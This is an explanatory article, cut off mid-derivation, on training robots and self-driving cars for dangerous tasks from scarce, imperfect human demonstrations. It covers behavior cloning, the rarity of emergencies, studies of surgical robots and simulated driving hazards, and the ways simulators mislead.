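# Training and explaining AI for dangerous tasks from scarce and imperfect human knowledge

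## Why dangerous tasks yield few good demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a machine to perform a skill using recordings of someone who already has it. Researchers have used it to teach cars to steer and robot arms to grasp. It works best when people can perform the task repeatedly and cheaply while sensors record them. Emergency driving, surgery and flying on a failed engine do not allow this. Nobody can arrange a hundred real near-collisions to record, and the people who handle such situations well are few, busy and sometimes out of practice. Engineers therefore start with a small number of recordings of mixed quality, and they usually have to explain to a hospital, a regulator or a passenger what the finished machine responds to.

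### The vocabulary, with one car

A car travels at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h) toward a stopped obstacle 20 m ahead. Its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s every second. Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, here 144/12, so the car needs 12 m and has 8 m to spare. At 12 m/s, it covers those 8 m in two thirds of a second.

Suppose the car's controller makes ten decisions a second. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action for each situation. Here the situation is the car's distance from the obstacle and its speed, and the action is how hard to brake. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) writes a policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. If a driver brakes fully at once, the trajectory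 starts at 20 m and 12 m/s, with braking at 6 m/s². At the next decision the car is at 18.83 m and 11.4 m/s, and the driver keeps braking at 6 m/s² until the car stops 8 m short of the obstacle. The attempt lasts two seconds, so its *horizon*, the number of decisions, is 20. The same driver could coast through the first six decisions and still stop in time, but coasting through a seventh would leave only 11.6 m for braking, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s.

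A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person, or another competent controller, produces for a learner to use. The simplest use is *behavior cloning*: cut the demonstrations into pairs of situation and action, and train the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. In symbols, training looks for the network parameters θ that minimize

(1/M) Σ ℓ(aⱼ, f(sⱼ, θ))

where M is the number of recorded pairs, f is the policy's output and ℓ is a penalty for disagreeing with the demonstrator. With a squared penalty, a policy that brakes at 5 where the driver braked at 6 adds 1 to the sum. Nothing in the formula refers to the obstacle. The policy gets credit for resembling the driver, whatever the driver did, and it can suffer from compounding error, the growth of small copying errors as they lead it into situations nobody recorded.

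*Reinforcement learning* does not need the driver. The policy tries actions, and a numerical *reward* scores each step. Training aims to increase the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. (Many methods give later rewards less weight.) A designer might subtract 1,000 points for a collision and, to spare the passengers, 1 point for every decision that brakes harder than 4 m/s². An immediate full stop then has a return of −20. Steady braking at 4 m/s² has a return of 0 and leaves the car 2 m from the obstacle.

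### Four causes of scarcity

Good demonstrations of a dangerous task may be scarce because the event is rare, because demonstrating it could hurt someone, because few people can demonstrate it well, or because ethics or law forbids staging it. A single task can face all four obstacles, and a remedy for one can leave the others in place.

The clearest measurement of how rare dangerous situations are comes from driving. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from Waymo, the robotaxi company, for unusual situations such as debris on the road, vehicles cutting in or complicated construction zones. An automated filter selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, leaving some 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total. The dataset Waymo released contains 4,021 segments showing such situations, about 12 hours in all, and some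 of that is autonomous driving rather than human demonstration. Many of the situations are awkward without being emergencies, and last-second stops are even rarer.

Deliberately creating an emergency to practise the response can be fatal. On 30 May 2017 three pilots took off from Renmark in South Australia to practise an engine failure in a twin-engine Cessna 441. One was undergoing a proficiency check, the company's chief pilot was conducting it, and a government inspector sat behind them to assess the chief pilot. According to *Loss of control and collision with terrain involving Cessna 441, VH-XMJ* (2020), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the crew simulated the failure at about 400 ft. The aircraft did not climb or hold speed as expected, nobody restored normal power, and about 40 seconds later the pilots lost control. All three died. The manufacturer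 recommended practising the manoeuvre at 5,000 ft, where a crew has room to recover, and the ATSB advises doing it in a simulator if possible. Nobody meant the flight as training data for a machine, but a machine learning to handle engine failures would need this kind of demonstration. Investigators had a record of the aircraft's position and altitude, but it carried too little recording equipment for them to establish how the pilots had handled the controls.

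In surgery, the need for experts limits the supply of demonstrations. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to remove a rabbit's appendix. Before their work, surgeons had to give demonstrations on the robot itself, which produced small collections tied to one machine. Yet in a US sample of admissions from 2012 to 2019, surgeons did about three quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations with hand-held instruments, whose motion was not recorded. Yee and colleagues found a way to record it, but the amounts are still modest. Two surgeons working through a morning and an afternoon on two dead specimens produced 533 usable attempts, totaling 74 minutes. Work on four live rabbits, approved by an animal-care committee, produced 849 more. An appendix can be removed only once, so the surgeon rehearsed each animal's cut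 several times with the current off and made one real cut at the end. At most four of the 849 demonstrations therefore show electricity cutting living tissue.

The law can also forbid staging an emergency in the setting that matters. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAT.OP.MPA.275 Simulated abnormal situations in flight* requires commercial operators to ensure that nobody simulates an emergency while the aircraft carries passengers or cargo. For non-commercial flying, the authority's *NCC.OP.200 Simulated situations in flight* lets training organisations simulate emergencies with student pilots on board. Lawful demonstrations therefore come from training flights, where the crew expects trouble and the cabin is empty, and a recording of a full airliner in difficulty can come only from a real emergency.

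The Renmark crash and the British rule are two reasons why engineers can seldom make up for the rarity of dangerous situations by staging them.

### The curse of rarity

If an emergency occurs in one of every 10,000 hours of driving, and the hours are independent, a fleet that records 1,000 hours has a 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 9.5%, chance of capturing at least one example. The fleet needs about 6,900 hours for a 50% chance and about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

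If an emergency occurs about once in 10,000 hours of driving, collecting a hundred examples would take about a million hours of recording. If the emergency comes in twenty equally common forms, such as a child stepping out from behind a van or a ladder falling off a truck, those million hours would contain about five examples of each.

Liu and Feng (2022) named this difficulty in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They argue that a deep-learning system has trouble learning from rare events even when the dataset contains them. Behavior cloning shows why. At ten decisions a second, 10,000 hours of driving contain 360 million pairs of situation and action, and one two-second emergency stop supplies 20 of them. Suppose a policy never brakes during that stop and gets all 20 completely wrong. Each error adds a penalty of 6² = 36, but the average penalty over the dataset rises by only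 0.000002. The policy could therefore finish training with an excellent score and still drive the car into the obstacle.

The formal version concerns the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts each parameter of the network. Training estimates it by averaging over a sample of the data, which makes the estimate noisy. The 2024 version of Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* splits the data into ordinary samples and safety-critical ones, which make up a share p of the total. It assumes that the adjustments from ordinary samples cancel out on average, so setting them to zero removes noise without changing the average adjustment μ. If Y is the adjustment from one sample, its variance over all the data is E[Y²] − μ². If the typical size of an adjustment does not depend on whether the sample is critical, zeroing the ordinary samples reduces the variance to p·E[Y²]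 − μ², which is at most p times the original. For p = 1/10,000, including the ordinary data therefore makes the variance at least 10,000 times larger, and an engineer would need at least 10,000 times as much data to get an equally precise estimate. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in "rarity", which they define as −log₁₀ p, so the noise grows as 1/p.

How far the theorem applies depends on how well its two assumptions hold. The first holds in Liu and Feng's example of training simulated traffic to attack a vehicle under test, because calm driving teaches nothing about attacking. It holds less well for cloning a driver, because an ordinary stop at a traffic light teaches much of what an emergency stop requires. Liu and Feng say the second assumption holds roughly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. Once the policy fits ordinary driving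 well, the updates from ordinary samples should shrink, and the noise with them. So 1/p describes a hard case, and many learners will do better. Liu and Feng also point out that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours, which suggests that a system that can reason from general knowledge could need far fewer examples of each danger.

Dangerous moments also become rarer as a fleet gets safer, leaving less data for further improvement. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once every 100 million miles. Crash records alone would not be enough, because a learner also needs near misses to see which actions worked. Someone must also pick out the relevant seconds, since most of the trajectory before a crash is ordinary driving.

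Critical moments are hard to pick out for the same reason they are hard to record, which is that they are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of critical moments and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. In a million moments, of which 100 are critical, it finds 99 and flags about 10,000 others, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, worked with more than 10,000 ordinary samples for each critical one. They describe earlier methods as either overcautious or prone to missing events. Their method first discards the obviously safe samples, then trains a finer classifier on the rest. It beat the older methods on two simulated toy problems, a lunar lander and a walking robot. Waymo's filter had a much lower share of false alarms than the detector in the example,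 but people still had to discard about 70% of what it caught.

### Uneven data

Behavior cloning assumes, as Santana puts it, that the expert acts optimally, but real demonstrators often don't. A *flawed demonstration* is one that is inefficient, noisy, inconsistent, unsafe in part, or unsuccessful, and small human differences can produce one. In the braking example, a driver who reacts in half a second stops 2 m short of the obstacle. The same driver, tired and reacting in 0.8 seconds, hits it at 4.4 m/s. A novice who takes one second to react hits it at almost 7 m/s. All three recordings show somebody approaching an obstacle and braking hard, and cloning copies the two late responses as faithfully as the good one.

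Credentials are a weak guide to which kind a recording will be. The pilot under check at Renmark had 14,751 flying hours, including 988 on the Cessna 441, but nearly all of those 988 were flown before August 2014. The chief pilot had more than 1,000 hours on the type, but only about 17 in the previous 90 days. The ATSB judged that limited recent practice had probably degraded the skills the exercise required, and found that the chief pilot had been under heavy pressure for months. It listed both as factors that raised the risk, without concluding that they caused the crash. Anyone choosing demonstrators by their logbooks would have accepted both pilots. A second accident, at Mareeba in Queensland, was similar. The ATSB's *Collision with terrain following in-flight simulated engine failure* (2020) describes a pilot whose skills had likely decayed and an instructor with minimal experience of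 the aircraft.

Equipment also spoils demonstrations. Many researchers collect them by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot or simulated vehicle with a keyboard or joystick. A brake key is either up or down, so a driver who wants to brake at a steady 4 m/s² has to tap it. The recording then alternates between 0 and 6 m/s², neither of which the driver intended.

Competent people also disagree about what to do. Faced with the same obstacle, one driver brakes, another swerves left and a third swerves right, and each may be safe. Comparing a policy only with the path the vehicle took would penalize other sensible choices, so Xu and colleagues had expert raters score three possible five-second trajectories for the same moment in Waymo's dataset, from 0 to 10. Disagreement can also harm training. Networks that predict steering angles or brake pressures commonly output the centre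 of a bell curve. If half the demonstrations go left and half go right, the fitted curve centres on straight ahead, towards the obstacle.

### Trial and error as a substitute

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator, but it has to fail in order to learn. An untrained policy that picks at random between full braking and none decelerates at 3 m/s² on average and needs about 24 m to stop the car, so it hits the obstacle on most early attempts. Nobody can allow such failures on a road or in an operating theatre.

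Most such training therefore happens in simulation, where crashes do no harm but the simulator may be inaccurate. Liu and Feng note that errors in modelling other road users open a gap between simulated and real driving. These errors matter most in rare, dangerous encounters, where data for building the model is scarcest. Yee and colleagues considered the transfer from simulated to real soft tissue too unreliable, so they used their simulator to compare candidate designs, then trained the best one on recordings from live animals. They also cite earlier surgical successes, in which policies trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator carried out three assisting tasks on a live animal, including holding tissue back and picking up gauze. None of these tasks involved cutting with electric current.

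The curse of rarity also applies here. If the only large penalty is for a crash, and crashes become uncommon as the policy improves, almost no attempt provides information about crashes. In the special case of generating tests for autonomous vehicles, Liu and Feng report that they greatly reduced the noise by training only on safety-critical moments, which someone first has to define.

Somebody also has to write the reward, which is another form of human knowledge and can be just as flawed. If the gap in the example were 13 m, only hard braking would avoid the obstacle. But if the designer had set a penalty of 5 points for a collision and 1 point for each hard-braking decision, crashing would score better than braking. Real scoring schemes contain milder versions of this mistake. Xu and colleagues criticize a popular driving benchmark for weighting progress and comfort heavily and for penalizing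 any departure from the road, even though a driver in an emergency may be right to brake violently or put two wheels on the verge.

### What else a person can supply

Demonstrations are only one way to give an AI human knowledge, and for a dangerous task they are often the hardest to obtain. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that learn from loosely worded rules, spoken or written commands, records of where a person looked, labels that break a task into stages, and preferences between behaviors. The table lists six forms of knowledge, each applied to the braking car.

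| Form | What the person does | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | Drives the approach and stops in time | Skill, equipment and time for every attempt, plus exposure to the danger unless a simulator stands in |
| Corrections | Watches the policy drive and takes over, or names the right action, when it brakes late | Unbroken alertness, with two thirds of a second to notice the error |
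| Rankings | Watches two recorded stops and picks the better one | Little time and no danger, but each answer carries at most one bit of information |
| Rules | Writes "brake fully when the stopping distance nears the gap" | Hard thinking at the start, then a growing list of exceptions |
| Attention | Wears an eye tracker, or marks what matters in each picture | Special equipment, or tedious marking frame by frame |
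| Reasons | Explains "I braked because the van hid the crossing" | Time for every event, and a memory that may tidy up what happened |

The forms of knowledge that take less effort to provide contain less information about what to do. A demonstration of one full stop gives a learner 20 exact pairs of situation and action, whereas a ranking establishes only that one stop was better than another. A rule covers every speed and distance, including combinations nobody has driven, but it is wrong wherever its author failed to foresee something, such as ice. Rankings and reasons have one large advantage for dangerous work because people can give them safely afterwards, about events that nobody would repeat.

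Explainable reinforcement learning tries to produce policies whose decisions a person can follow, and human knowledge helps with that as well as with performance. But in discussing the future of the field, Qing and colleagues note that labelling large amounts of data takes a long time and that expert trajectories for dangerous tasks are hard to gather. Engineers must therefore get both a good policy and a good explanation of it from a "limited amount of data containing suboptimal human knowledge with varying quality". Qing and colleagues do not measure how severe the shortage is, but they suggest methods that require less of people's time, such as using preferences to learn which behavior people want and, at the same time, which situations matter most to the outcome.

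Training a policy and explaining it are harder together than apart when both rely on the same few demonstrations. Suppose there are ten good recordings of emergency stops, and in all ten the obstacle is a car with its brake lights on. A policy that responds to distance and one that responds to red lights will match the recordings equally well, but they will behave differently when the obstacle is a fallen tree. An *explanation*, a readable account of what the policy responds to, should help people tell the two apart, and its *fidelity* is how closely it matches what the policy computes. But the people judging the explanation have the same ten recordings, in which "it brakes because the car ahead is close" fits both policies.

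## Recording expert skill away from the danger

More recordings, of more varied stops, would distinguish a policy that responds to distance from one that responds to red lights. Engineers have four main ways to collect them without putting anyone at risk. They can fix sensors to the tools an expert already uses, which keeps the real setting and the expert's normal habits but records a human hand instead of the machine that will later do the job. They can have someone operate the machine on a physical stand-in, such as a dead animal's organ or a model of one, which gives recordings that fit the machine, but the stand-in doesn't bleed or breathe. They can use existing video, which shows a wide variety of real operations and roads but doesn't record the motions and forces involved. Finally, they can use a simulator, which can repeat any hazard thousands of times, but the quality of the lessons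 depends on how accurately it imitates the world.

Researchers in surgery have tried all four.

### Sensors on the surgeon's own instruments

In keyhole surgery, each instrument passes through a trocar, a short tube in the wall of the abdomen. The tube holds the shaft at one point, so the instrument can only tilt in two directions, roll, and slide in and out. Yee and colleagues used this constraint in their September 2026 rabbit study to record a surgeon's movements with a small logger on the part of the shaft that stays outside the body. An inertial sensor measures tilt and roll. A time-of-flight sensor, which times reflected light, measures the distance from the logger to the trocar, and subtracting that distance from the length of the shaft gives the depth of the tip. A magnet on the handle and a sensor that measures its field show how far the jaws are open. A separate channel records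 when the surgeon presses the pedal for the electric cutting current.

Each of these signals arrives late, by a different amount. In the first version of the logger, tilt and roll were about 25 milliseconds late, the camera picture 42, the jaws 79 and the depth 349. The depth delay arose mostly because the logger's software smoothed the readings. Without correction, the recording would pair the depth of one moment with the tilt of another. If the brake sensor in the braking car lagged the camera by the same 349 milliseconds, the car would travel 4.2 m before the recording showed the driver braking. A driver who braked at 20 m would seem to have waited until 15.8 m, and cloning would teach the policy to brake late.

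To measure the delays, Yee and colleagues had a robot arm move an instrument back and forth through a trocar at various speeds while the arm recorded the true position of the tip. They modelled each sensor's response as a pure delay L plus a lag with time constant T, which together make slow movements appear L + T late. Shifting the signal in time corrects a pure delay, but it cannot restore the size of fast movements, which a lag also shrinks. At one cycle per second, the depth sensor registered only 42% of the true motion. Even so, shifting each channel back by its own delay cut the depth error during movement from 2.69 to 1.36 mm. In a simulator, a policy trained on the corrected recordings lifted the appendix in 13 of 16 attempts. The same policy trained on uncorrected recordings succeeded in 3 of 16, although it predicted the surgeon's recorded actions slightly better.

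Those figures come from the version of the logger that the team used on dead rabbits. For live animals they built a wireless version with a faster depth sensor. Its delay was about 60 milliseconds, which left less to correct. In one operating-room session they recorded 1,003 attempts on four live rabbits. They dropped 154, mostly because the sensor data was faulty or the recording showed something other than the procedure. The remaining 849 demonstrations total 135 minutes. The policy trained on them receives the camera picture and the position of each instrument, but not the jaw opening, because a policy that receives it tends to learn to keep closing the jaws whenever they are already closed.

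The policy then ran on four other live rabbits in a single day, controlling two robot arms with the cutting current enabled. For each animal, a surgeon placed the instruments, compared their starting positions with those in the demonstrations, and handed over control. In three of the four, the policy grasped the appendix, lifted it, brought up the second instrument and cut, without the surgeon touching either instrument. This took 34, 17 and 15 seconds. In the fourth, the left arm started with its joints in an awkward configuration, and a safety governor stopped the arm before the policy could act. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four animals survived the following week of observation.

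The surgeon pressed a key to move the policy from one phase of the operation to the next, and so decided when to cut. The policy's input covers only the last 0.2 seconds, which is too little to determine whether it should be lifting or cutting. Yee and colleagues had trained another network to infer the phase from video, but with the endoscope they used on the live animals, its output matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of control steps, about the rate expected from guessing among four phases. They say explicitly that they don't claim full autonomy. The experiment shows that a policy can learn the movements of a short procedure from hand-held instruments and carry them out in a living animal, but not that it can judge when the tissue is ready.

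Three animals are also too few to estimate a success rate. A policy that failed on one animal in three would still succeed on three in a row about 30% of the time. Yee and colleagues report that the cutting jaws were closed in every sample taken while the current was on, but much of that result is due to one of their five interlocks, which blocks the current unless the jaws are closed. The fourth animal shows a limit of recording from hand-held tools. The demonstrations contain no robot joint positions, so no number of them could have taught the policy which arm configurations to avoid.

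Yee and colleagues also tested how much dead tissue helps as a stand-in by training the live-animal policy both from scratch and from a policy already trained on dead rabbits. With a quarter of the live recordings, about 210, starting from the dead-rabbit policy reduced the error in predicting the surgeon's actions by 14%. With half of them it made no difference, and with all of them the improvement was about 1%. These results suggest that dead-tissue demonstrations add little once a team has several hundred live ones, though they might still help a team with only fifty. Yee and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue, but the results don't establish this because both policies trained on live recordings.

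### Teleoperation on organs outside the body

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave up live tissue in return for far more data and a robot that performed its part of a gallbladder removal without help. The robot puts three clips on each of two tubes, the cystic duct (which drains the gallbladder) and the cystic artery (which supplies it with blood), and then cuts each tube. A high-level policy produces an instruction in words based on the scene, and a low-level policy turns it into motion. The instruction normally names the next task, but if the high-level policy detects a mistake, it raises a flag and issues a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me".

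*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) published the recordings used to train the system. They contain about 18,300 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, or about 20 hours in total. More than a quarter of the demonstrations, about 5,155, begin with instruments the operator had deliberately misplaced and show how to recover. These are useful because errors compound over the procedure's 17 tasks. A policy that got each task right 98% of the time, independently, would complete the whole sequence only 71% of the time. To reach 95%, it would need to get every task right 99.7% of the time or be able to repair its errors.

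The operators collected more than 500 demonstrations from each gallbladder by repeating each task on the same tube. They could do this because they used clips that did not latch and stopped the scissors before the blades closed. They used a real clip or made a real cut only in the last repetition. Hansen and colleagues then edited the recorded motion of the scissors to make the blades close, so the final movement in most of the cuts in the data is computer-generated.

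The stand-in made the work easier in other ways too. Someone had already dissected each gallbladder to expose both tubes, and a clamp kept the bile in. The team excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. A surgical resident trained two research assistants as the operators, and one of them handled 31 of the 34 organs. Using research assistants avoids the shortage of surgeons, but the recordings mostly show one non-surgeon's way of doing the job.

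The robot completed the procedure without human help on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had seen before. It made mistakes and corrected them. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once until a language correction redirects it. It also shows the robot working with red dye on the tissue to imitate blood, although the training data contained no dyed tissue. Eight out of eight is a strong result for a sequence this long, but a policy with a true success rate of 69% would manage it about one time in twenty. Kim and colleagues call the achievement "step-level autonomy". The robot chose its own next action, which the rabbit policy could not do, but it worked on prepared organs with no circulation, where a wrong cut could not cause a haemorrhage.

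### Adding video of operations

Surgical robots in hospitals already record the surgeon's movements as a by-product. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures in 2025 on one such robot, the da Vinci, which SRT-H also used. The da Vinci's position readings are imprecise, and policies trained on them directly often fail. In *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, Kim, Zhao and Schmidgall avoided this problem by predicting each movement relative to the instrument's current position, and they suggested that hospital recordings might be usable without further correction. Obtaining those recordings is the harder problem. Video is much easier to get, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SurgVIL* that regulations and robot manufacturers often restrict access to the motion data from clinical operations.

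SurgVIL (August 2026) estimates the missing motion from the video. Software draws a 3D model of the instrument, adjusts its position until the drawing matches the video frame, and repeats this for each frame. The change in position between frames is the action label. The estimated positions are off by an average of 6.3 mm for a needle driver and 9.5 mm for curved scissors. Chen and colleagues combined these rough labels with exact ones from a robot working on models, and gave the video half as much weight in training.

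They tested three policies, with 20 trials in each setting. ACT learns the task from scratch, π0 has prior training on general robot data, and GR00T-H has prior training on surgical robots. The table gives the number of successful cuts, first with training on 700 demonstrations on a model gallbladder, then with 700 video episodes added.

| Policy | Model gallbladder (familiar) | Real tissue, normal anatomy | Real tissue, abnormal or poorly exposed |
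| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT | 16, then 17 | 3, then 14 | 3, then 10 |
| π0 | 10, then 13 | 0, then 7 | 2, then 4 |
| GR00T-H | 16, then 14 | 4, then 11 | 5, then 10 |

Policies that did very well on the model mostly failed on real tissue, often because they targeted the wrong tube or misjudged depth. Video helped a lot, but even the best policy missed or did damage in half of the abnormal cases. Those cases resemble the organs that Hansen and colleagues left out.

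The gain on the cutting task probably overstates how much ordinary hospital video can help. The video for that task came from ImitateCholec and showed pig gallbladders under the same type of robot that Chen and colleagues used for testing, though they did not use the recorded motion. Picking up a needle is a fairer test, because most of that video came from two public surgical collections, one of them of prostate operations. Across the three policies combined, successful pick-ups rose from 11 of 60 to 25 on pig liver and gallbladder, and from 6 of 60 to 12 on chicken breast with fake blood. On the suture pad where the robot had practised, they fell from 48 to 44. Doubling the number of suture-pad demonstrations instead did not help on tissue, where the robot succeeded in 5 of 60 attempts on each kind.

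These results seem to conflict with the rabbit study, in which a depth error of 2.7 mm was enough to ruin the lift. Yee and colleagues tried locating their instruments by video, found a typical error of 10.7 mm, and decided that they needed sensors. The kind of error probably explains the difference. SurgVIL takes its labels from the change between frames, so an estimate that is always 6 mm too deep still gives the right movement. A timing error varies with the speed of the hand, so it does not cancel out. SurgVIL also had exact demonstrations to learn the movement from, so it could use the video largely to learn what real tissue looks like.

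The evidence is less clear on whether video needs motion labels at all. When Chen and colleagues set every label in the video to zero, most of the benefit disappeared. On liver, the needle policies succeeded 11 times out of 60, the same as with no video. But a zero label teaches the policy to stay still, so this is a harsh test of unlabeled video. *Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to predict the next frames of unlabeled surgical video before it learns from labeled demonstrations which actions to take. Average success rose from 63.5% to 77.8% with the same number of labeled demonstrations, though only on four simulated tasks.

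### Generated hazards for cars

Driving companies have plenty of video with matching motion data, but very little of it shows emergencies. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated emergencies. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on an enormous and varied set of videos and produces interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with laser pulses), which its cars rely on. Because Genie 3 was trained on far more than Waymo's own driving, the Waymo World Model can show things the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, or an elephant in the road.

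Engineers can control a scene by describing it in words, rearranging the road and the other road users, or changing what Waymo's car does and seeing how the scene then develops. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

Waymo says that its cars drive billions of miles in virtual worlds and that scenes like these prepare them for rare events. Its announcement supports this with example videos but includes no measurement of crashes avoided or of how closely a generated hazard matches a real one. That match would be difficult to measure for the elephant, since the fleet has no recording to compare it with.

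Simulation already in use is less inventive. According to kashyap7x, in *World Modeling for Physical AI*, it mostly rebuilds recorded scenes and changes the traffic in them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, work this way and do report measurements. Their team includes engineers at Huawei, which makes the driving system that they tested. The method has four steps:

1. They train a base policy by imitation on recorded drives, then let it plan its way through the same scenes. Any scene where its plan hits something or leaves the road counts as a failure. In one experiment the base policy failed in 5,340 of about 50,000 scenes.
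2. They rebuild each of those scenes in 3D from the camera and lidar recordings, as a cloud of small colored blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. Cars and people are separate objects, so the software can move them.
3. A network trained on traffic gives the other road users new behavior. It can steer them toward trouble, for example by making a car cut in with little room, and turn one recorded scene into hundreds.
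4. The policy practises in these scenes by reinforcement learning.

The last step is needed because a generated hazard comes without a demonstration of how to handle it. Human skill enters indirectly, through a reward that the engineers wrote (for avoiding collisions, making progress and driving smoothly) and through the base policy. In outline, training maximizes

E[return] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the base policy, KL measures how far the new policy's choices have moved away from it, and β sets the price of moving. Without the second term, the policy could become good at emergencies and forget how to drive normally.

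The tests in *World Engine* include 288 difficult four-second scenes kept out of training. The base policy got through 73.66% of them without a collision or leaving the road, and the retrained policy got through 88.89%, so failures fell by more than half. Reinforcement learning on the recorded failures, without rebuilding them as interactive scenes, left the success rate at 73.35%. Rebuilding them with the original traffic raised it to 77.96%, so most of the improvement came from varying what the other drivers did. A variant trained on synthetic replays reached 87.20%, but its score for progress along the route fell from 46.71 to 32.49, and it is easier to avoid failure for four seconds when making little progress.

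The full method improved safety without that loss of progress, but it was trained and tested in the same kind of simulator, so some of the gain may come from learning the simulator's quirks. On their project page, Li and colleagues equate the improvement with 14 times as much ordinary training data. They got that figure by extending a curve, because their largest training set was only about twice the size of the one the retrained policy started from.

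The page also advertises a 45.5% reduction in collisions for Huawei's production system, whose base policy had learned from 80,000 hours of driving. According to the paper, that figure comes from 643 simulated scenes in which another car cuts in. Collisions at intersections fell by 24.1% and those with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. In 10,986 simulated scenes of more ordinary driving, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2%. On real roads in Shanghai, the retrained policy drove about 200 km without an intervention by the safety driver, while the base policy needed one. If interventions happen once every 200 km on average, a car will complete 200 km without one about 37% of the time. The road test is therefore compatible with no improvement, and the evidence for World Engine comes from the simulations.

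### How a simulated hazard can mislead

The most obvious danger is that the simulator's physics are wrong. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 6 m/s², but the real car brakes at only 5 m/s² on a damp road. In the simulator, the policy can learn to coast through the first six decisions and still stop in the remaining 12.8 m. On the damp road, the same policy hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. Training won't reveal the problem, because the policy stops in time in the simulator.

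Errors can also make a policy look more dangerous in simulation than it is. Yee and colleagues gave their simulated organs a typical stiffness for soft tissue without fitting it to the rabbits. In 3 of 16 simulated attempts, the policy they chose pushed an instrument more than 10 mm out of line with its trocar. It never did so in 18 minutes on a dead rabbit or in the live animals. The error did no harm here, but a team that trusted the simulator could have rejected a good policy.

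The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* says the usual remedy is to vary lighting, friction and tissue texture at random during training, so that the policy can't depend on one exact value. If the simulated car's braking deceleration varied between 4 and 7 m/s², a policy that had to stop every time would learn to allow 18 m and brake almost at once. It would be safe on the damp road but would brake harder or earlier than necessary on a dry one. On ice, at 2 m/s², it would still crash, because the training range didn't include deceleration that low.

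People are harder to simulate accurately than brakes. When World Engine searches for failures, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so the system can record a collision that a real driver would have avoided by giving way. The network that later controls the traffic does react, but according to the World Engine paper it imitates pedestrians and cyclists less faithfully. That may be one reason why collisions with them fell least among the difficult scenes. If simulated drivers cut in more aggressively than real ones, a policy learns to brake for cars that would have stayed in their lane, which risks a rear-end collision. A policy trained with drivers who always make room learns to force its way into traffic.

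Rebuilt scenes also look realistic only near the path that the recording car took. Visual faults develop farther away, so the view is worst when the policy swerves hard, as it may need to in an emergency. Waymo says that its model avoids this by generating the missing parts of the scene. Those parts are plausible guesses, and a wrong guess about what is behind a parked van could leave out a hazard that the policy needs to avoid.

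Even in a simulator with perfect physics and traffic, an expert may behave differently because nothing is at stake. A driver who expects an obstacle might react in 0.3 seconds and stop the example car 4.4 m short of it. If the same driver took 0.8 seconds to react on a real road, the car would hit the obstacle. Knowing that a crash is harmless could also encourage the driver to brake late or swerve recklessly. An AI trained by cloning the driver would learn either habit.

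Surgeons who rehearse have a similar problem. The current was off for nearly all of the rabbit demonstrations, so the surgeon could hold the pedal down for any length of time without burning anything. Surgeons decide when to let go by watching living tissue separate, which a rehearsal cannot show. Recording the operations surgeons already perform would restore the stakes, but complications would then appear in the data only as often as they happen to patients.

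## Covering the situations an expert rarely enters

Skilled people make few mistakes, so recordings of them contain few corrections. A driver who always brakes in good time never shows what to do when the car is 13 m from an obstacle and still moving at 12 m/s. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes this problem in a small drone trained by behavior cloning. The drone correctly backed away from an obstacle but kept flying backward after a clear path had opened. The expert had nearly always flown forward, so the recordings contained little backward flight and hardly any examples of how to end it.

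Starting demonstrations with misplaced instruments, as Hansen and colleagues did, covers only the misplacements somebody thinks of. A policy also makes its own errors, which lead it into situations that nobody chose to demonstrate.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert in one of every 1,000 situations from the expert's trajectories, so its error rate ε is 0.001. The task has a horizon H of 100 decisions, which is ten seconds of driving for the example car. Each decision receives a penalty between 0 and 1, and the expert's decisions all receive 0.

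1. Until its first mistake, the policy is in situations the expert also visits. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most ε.
2. After the mistake, the policy may be somewhere the recordings don't cover. In the worst case it pays 1 for that step and for every step that remains. A mistake at step 1 costs 100, and a mistake at step 100 costs 1.
3. Adding up chance times cost over all the steps gives ε(100 + 99 + … + 1), which is εH(H + 1)/2, or about 5.

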